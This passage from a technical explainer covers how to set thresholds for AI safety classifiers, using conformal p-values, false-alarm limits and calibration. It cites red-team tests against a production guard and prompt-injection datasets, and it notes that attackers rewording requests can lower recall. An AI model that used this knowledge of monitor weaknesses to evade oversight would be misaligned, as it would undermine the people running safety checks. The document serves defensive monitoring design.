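Setting a threshold by the share of traffic it flags requires only a ranking, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. Such a threshold directly limits how often users get a refusal, but it doesn't show how much harm gets through. Cunningham and colleagues used attackers to test for that. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, they found one attack that got the production system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in substantial detail.

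Neither document reports how bad a missed weapons request is relative to a wrong refusal, how common weapons requests are, or the precision of the flags. They also don't report whether the scores are calibrated, whether people review any flagged exchanges, or how Anthropic chose the production system's two thresholds. If a missed request were 10,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and no one reviewed the result, the system should refuse when the probability of a weapons request is above about 0.01%. Outsiders can't tell what trade-off Anthropic has made without knowing how many exchanges near the threshold are harmful.

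The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, while Anthropic's announcement calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05% under either definition, but the difference matters for precision, because under the paper's definition the 500 refusals in a million queries could be mostly correct or mostly wrong.

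## Limiting false alarms without calibrated probabilities

An operator who only wants to limit false alarms does not need calibrated scores. They can run the guard model on messages known to be safe and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, require only that a higher score means a higher chance of belonging to the target class. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* likewise points out that with one fixed threshold, all that matters is whether a score is above or below it.

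Recalibration has serious drawbacks for an operator who only wants to limit false alarms. Fitting a mapping from scores to probabilities requires labelled unsafe messages, which are rare in live traffic, and the operator would never use the resulting probabilities.

### The conformal method

Conformal prediction turns this idea into a rule with a guarantee. The operator first freezes the guard model and its template, then scores *n* safe messages that played no part in training. For each new message *x* with score *s*(*x*), the software counts how many of those safe messages score at least as high and computes a p-value:

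*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of safe messages with *s*ᵢ ≥ *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

The software flags the new message if its p-value is at or below the chosen limit. With 2,000 safe messages and a limit of 1%, it flags the message only if at most 19 of the safe messages score as high, because 20/2,001 is just under 0.01 and 21/2,001 is above it. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so with a limit of 0.1%, the software can't flag anything unless it has at least 999 safe messages.

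The proof relies on ranks. If the new message is safe and comes from the same traffic as the other 2,000, its score is equally likely to have any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. The software flags it only if it is in the top 20, which has a probability of 20/2,001. Ties can only lower this probability.

This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order in which the calibration messages and the new safe message could have arrived is equally probable. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this condition, but a benchmark or last year's traffic may not. Only the safe messages have to be exchangeable, so attackers who reword unsafe requests can lower recall but can't break the limit on false alarms.

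A change in the safe traffic can push the false-alarm rate above its limit. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most *ε*, the false-alarm rate is at most the limit plus *ε*. With an *ε* of one percentage point, the rate could reach 2% under a 1% limit, and 1.1% under a 0.1% limit, which is eleven times the intended rate.

A p-value is not the probability that a message is safe. If the example service limits false alarms to 1% of safe messages, every flagged message has a p-value of 0.01 or less, yet about 93% of flagged messages are safe.

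### A test on phishing and spam emails

In the phishing test described earlier, Bista and colleagues also tried conformal thresholds based on 2,000 legitimate emails. The table compares these with the raw thresholds from the validation emails, again with a target of 1% false alarms. About half of the 7,991 test emails were phishing or spam. Besides Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the test included BERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

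| Source of the score | Distinct scores | False alarms, raw | Recall, raw | False alarms, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, deterministic | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, one random run | 33 | 3.6% | 87.2% | 0.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of three random runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

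Recalibration had left Claude's false-alarm rate at 4.0%. The conformal threshold met the target but lowered Claude's recall by about six points. GPT-4o lost much more recall. The next lower threshold would have exceeded the false-alarm limit, so the method had to use one that missed nearly half of the unwanted emails. Averaging three runs provided more possible thresholds and raised recall from 28.5% to 73.2%.

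The comparison probably overstates what the conformal method adds. If Claude's raw threshold had flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, it would almost certainly not have flagged 4% of similar test emails. More likely, the raw method flagged every email tied at the threshold, however many there were. Moving up to the next score whenever a tied group broke the limit would probably have given the same threshold as the conformal method. With BERT's finer scores, the two methods hardly differed.

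Breaking ties at random can also recover recall. It raised deterministic GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could pass once and get flagged the next time.

Bista and colleagues also tested the effect of a change in safe traffic. They set BERT's threshold using legitimate emails from the Enron collection, then applied it to legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, another public collection. The false-alarm rate was 2.1%, about twice the limit.

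### An average over calibration sets

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one, and the threshold computed from it may be too low by chance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that when scores have no ties, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (*n* + 1) times the limit, rounded down.

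With 2,000 safe messages and a 1% limit, about 47% of calibration sets lead to a false-alarm rate above 1%, and one in twenty leads to a rate of about 1.4% or more. The spread is wider, relative to the limit, when the calibration set is the minimum size. With 999 safe messages and a 0.1% limit, one set in twenty leads to a rate of at least 0.3%, or about 3,000 false flags a day on the example service instead of 1,000.

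Tong and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 1,000 data sets and choosing the lowest threshold that kept false alarms at or below 5% in each. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Their remedy is to allow fewer safe messages above the threshold. If *α* is the limit and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it, the operator picks the largest number *m* that satisfies

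Σ C(*n*, *j*) *α*ʲ(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ *δ*, summed from *j* = 0 to *m*,

and flags a message if at most *m* safe messages score as high. For 2,000 safe messages, a 1% limit and a *δ* of 5%, *m* is 12 instead of 19. The average false-alarm rate falls to about 0.65%, and some recall is lost with it.

This guarantee covers one limit chosen in advance. For operators who expect to change it, Bates and colleagues construct p-values valid at every limit at once. These p-values are larger than the ordinary ones, so the classifier flags fewer messages. With 1,000 safe messages and 90% confidence, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

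### Recall, subgroups and the share of correct flags

A limit on false alarms does not guarantee that the guard model catches anything. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied thresholds of this kind to Llama Guard's probability of "safe", computed after every turn of a conversation. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, false alarms stayed within the limit, but recall levelled off below 80%. On another dataset, with a classifier trained specifically for it, recall was close to 100%.

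The operator has to decide whether the limit on false alarms applies to each message or to each conversation. With a 1% limit per message, a safe conversation of ten turns could have up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues count a conversation as flagged if any of its turns crosses the threshold. Under that rule, the operator should calibrate the threshold on the most suspicious turn of each safe conversation.

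The guarantee doesn't cover subgroups either. If 10% of safe messages are in Spanish, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% on those and 0.5% on the rest averages 1%. To limit the rate in each language, an operator needs a separate set of safe messages for each.

The basic method also doesn't limit the share of flags that are false, but an extension can. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many items at once, works with conformal p-values. The software sorts the p-values of *M* messages, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *kq*/*M*, and flags the *k* messages with the smallest p-values. On average over calibration sets, at most a share *q* of the flags is false.

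Suppose the example service has 2,000 calibration messages and accepts that half of its flags are false. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, which a message gets by outscoring all 2,000. The procedure can flag this top group alone only if it contains at least 1,000 of the day's million messages. About 500 safe messages will land there by chance, so the guard model also has to place about 500 of the 1,000 unsafe ones there. Conformal methods can therefore limit the share of false flags, but only a guard model that ranks messages very well will flag many of them.

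### Limiting misses instead

The same method can limit misses if the operator calibrates on unsafe messages. The operator then sets the threshold low enough that few of these messages score below it, but the method no longer limits false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues tested this version on mathematical solutions, where "unsafe" meant incorrect. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. For guard models, exchangeability is harder to justify in this version because attackers control the unsafe messages and can change them after calibration.

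A model that returns only a verdict has no threshold to set. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, choose between system prompts instead. They run each prompt on labelled attacks and calculate an upper confidence bound on its miss rate. Among the prompts whose bound is below a set limit, they keep the one that passes the most harmless messages. On four datasets of attacks such as prompt injection, the chosen prompts' miss rates stayed within the limit on new items.

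An operator who compares several prompts must test each one on more attacks, because each extra prompt adds a chance that one passes by luck. To show with 95% confidence that a single prompt misses at most 5% of attacks, the operator must test it on at least 59 attacks with no misses. Comparing ten prompts requires at least 104 attacks for each, again with no misses.

### When the operator still needs probabilities

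An operator who limits false alarms still has to decide what the limit should be. In the earlier example with five risk groups, the cost-based threshold was a risk of 2%, and a 1% limit on false alarms happens to flag the same messages. If the cost of harm doubles, the threshold falls to 1%, and the operator should also review the group with a risk of 1.5%. That would raise the false-alarm rate to 2%, but the operator couldn't work out this new limit from the scores of safe messages alone.

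A change in the base rate causes the same problem. If unsafe messages become ten times rarer, a 1% limit still sends about 10,000 safe messages a day to reviewers, who now find about 80 unsafe ones. The reviews cost more than twice as much as the harm they prevent. With calibrated probabilities, the operator can correct for the new base rate and keep the 2% threshold. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives this easy adjustment to new costs and base rates as an important reason to calibrate.

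Combining signals also requires probabilities. *Optimally Efficient Sequential Calibration of Binary Classifiers to Minimize Classification Error* (2021) lists combining and comparing classifiers among the uses of calibrated scores. Suppose a self-harm classifier and a weapons classifier each give a message a p-value of 0.001. The two scores are equally unusual among safe messages, but if self-harm is a hundred times as common as weapons requests, the risks can differ by a factor of about a hundred. The operator therefore can't add up expected harms from p-values.

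Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values across messages to test whether a batch contains any unsafe item, assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values are not, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that for a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. They also provide a correction.

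The case for calibration is weaker when several models or tasks share a threshold. Conformal p-values already provide a common scale for false alarms, since each model has its own set of safe scores. Calibrated probabilities would add a common scale for risk, but only if calibration holds for every model and task. Shen tested this by choosing confidence thresholds for five general-purpose models on science questions, with a limit of 20% on the error rate, and applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each task reduced one model's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. Three models hardly changed, and the fifth had no answers left above the threshold. Shen did not repeat this test with Platt scaling, which might have done better.

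Finally, an operator may want to know how many harmful messages get through. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that a calibrated model helps estimate the average risk of deploying it. A conformal threshold provides no such estimate, since a classifier that meets the 1% limit could miss 200 harmful messages a day or 900. With either approach, the operator still needs to audit a random sample of passed messages.

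### The labels each approach needs

The table shows the minimum number of labelled messages needed for several goals. Platt scaling has no strict minimum, so the table gives roughly the number needed to estimate the offset with a standard error of 0.1, or about 10% in the odds.

| Goal | Safe messages | Unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms at most 1%, on average | 99 | 0 |
| False alarms at most 1%, with 95% confidence | 299 | 0 |
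| False alarms at most 0.1%, on average | 999 | 0 |
| False alarms at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence | 2,995 | 0 |
| Misses at most 10%, on average | 0 | 9 |
| Misses at most 10%, with 95% confidence | 0 | 29 |
| Platt scaling | several thousand | 100 |

False alarms are lowest when the software flags only messages that score higher than every safe one, but recall may then be very low. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 safe messages for a 1% limit on false alarms.

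Safe messages are easy to find because they make up 99.9% of the example service's traffic. Reviewers would have to label only about 1,000 random messages to find 999 safe ones, but about 29,000 to find 29 unsafe ones and 100,000 to find 100. They could also find 100 unsafe messages by labelling about 1,350 flagged ones, but could use these only to check calibration in the flagged range.

The operator may not have to label all the safe messages. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies calibration sets that contain some hidden outliers, which here would be unsafe messages. As long as these tend to score higher than the safe ones, they raise the threshold, so false alarms stay within the limit and recall falls. A random sample of 2,000 messages from the example service would contain about two unsafe ones. If both had the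 highest scores, the false-alarm rate under a 1% limit would fall only to about 0.9%. But under a 0.1% limit, the software could flag only messages that scored higher than at least one of those two.

Bashari and colleagues' remedy is to label only the highest-scoring items, for example the top 50, and remove those that turn out to be outliers. Removing suspicious items without labelling them also discards legitimate items with high scores, which lowers the threshold too far and pushes false alarms above the limit.

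An operator can also combine the two approaches. Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change how messages rank by score, so it leaves every conformal p-value unchanged. The operator can set the escalation threshold from costs, but never below the conformal threshold, which caps false alarms. If attackers then reword their requests, the probabilities may become wrong, but the cap still holds as long as the safe traffic stays the same.
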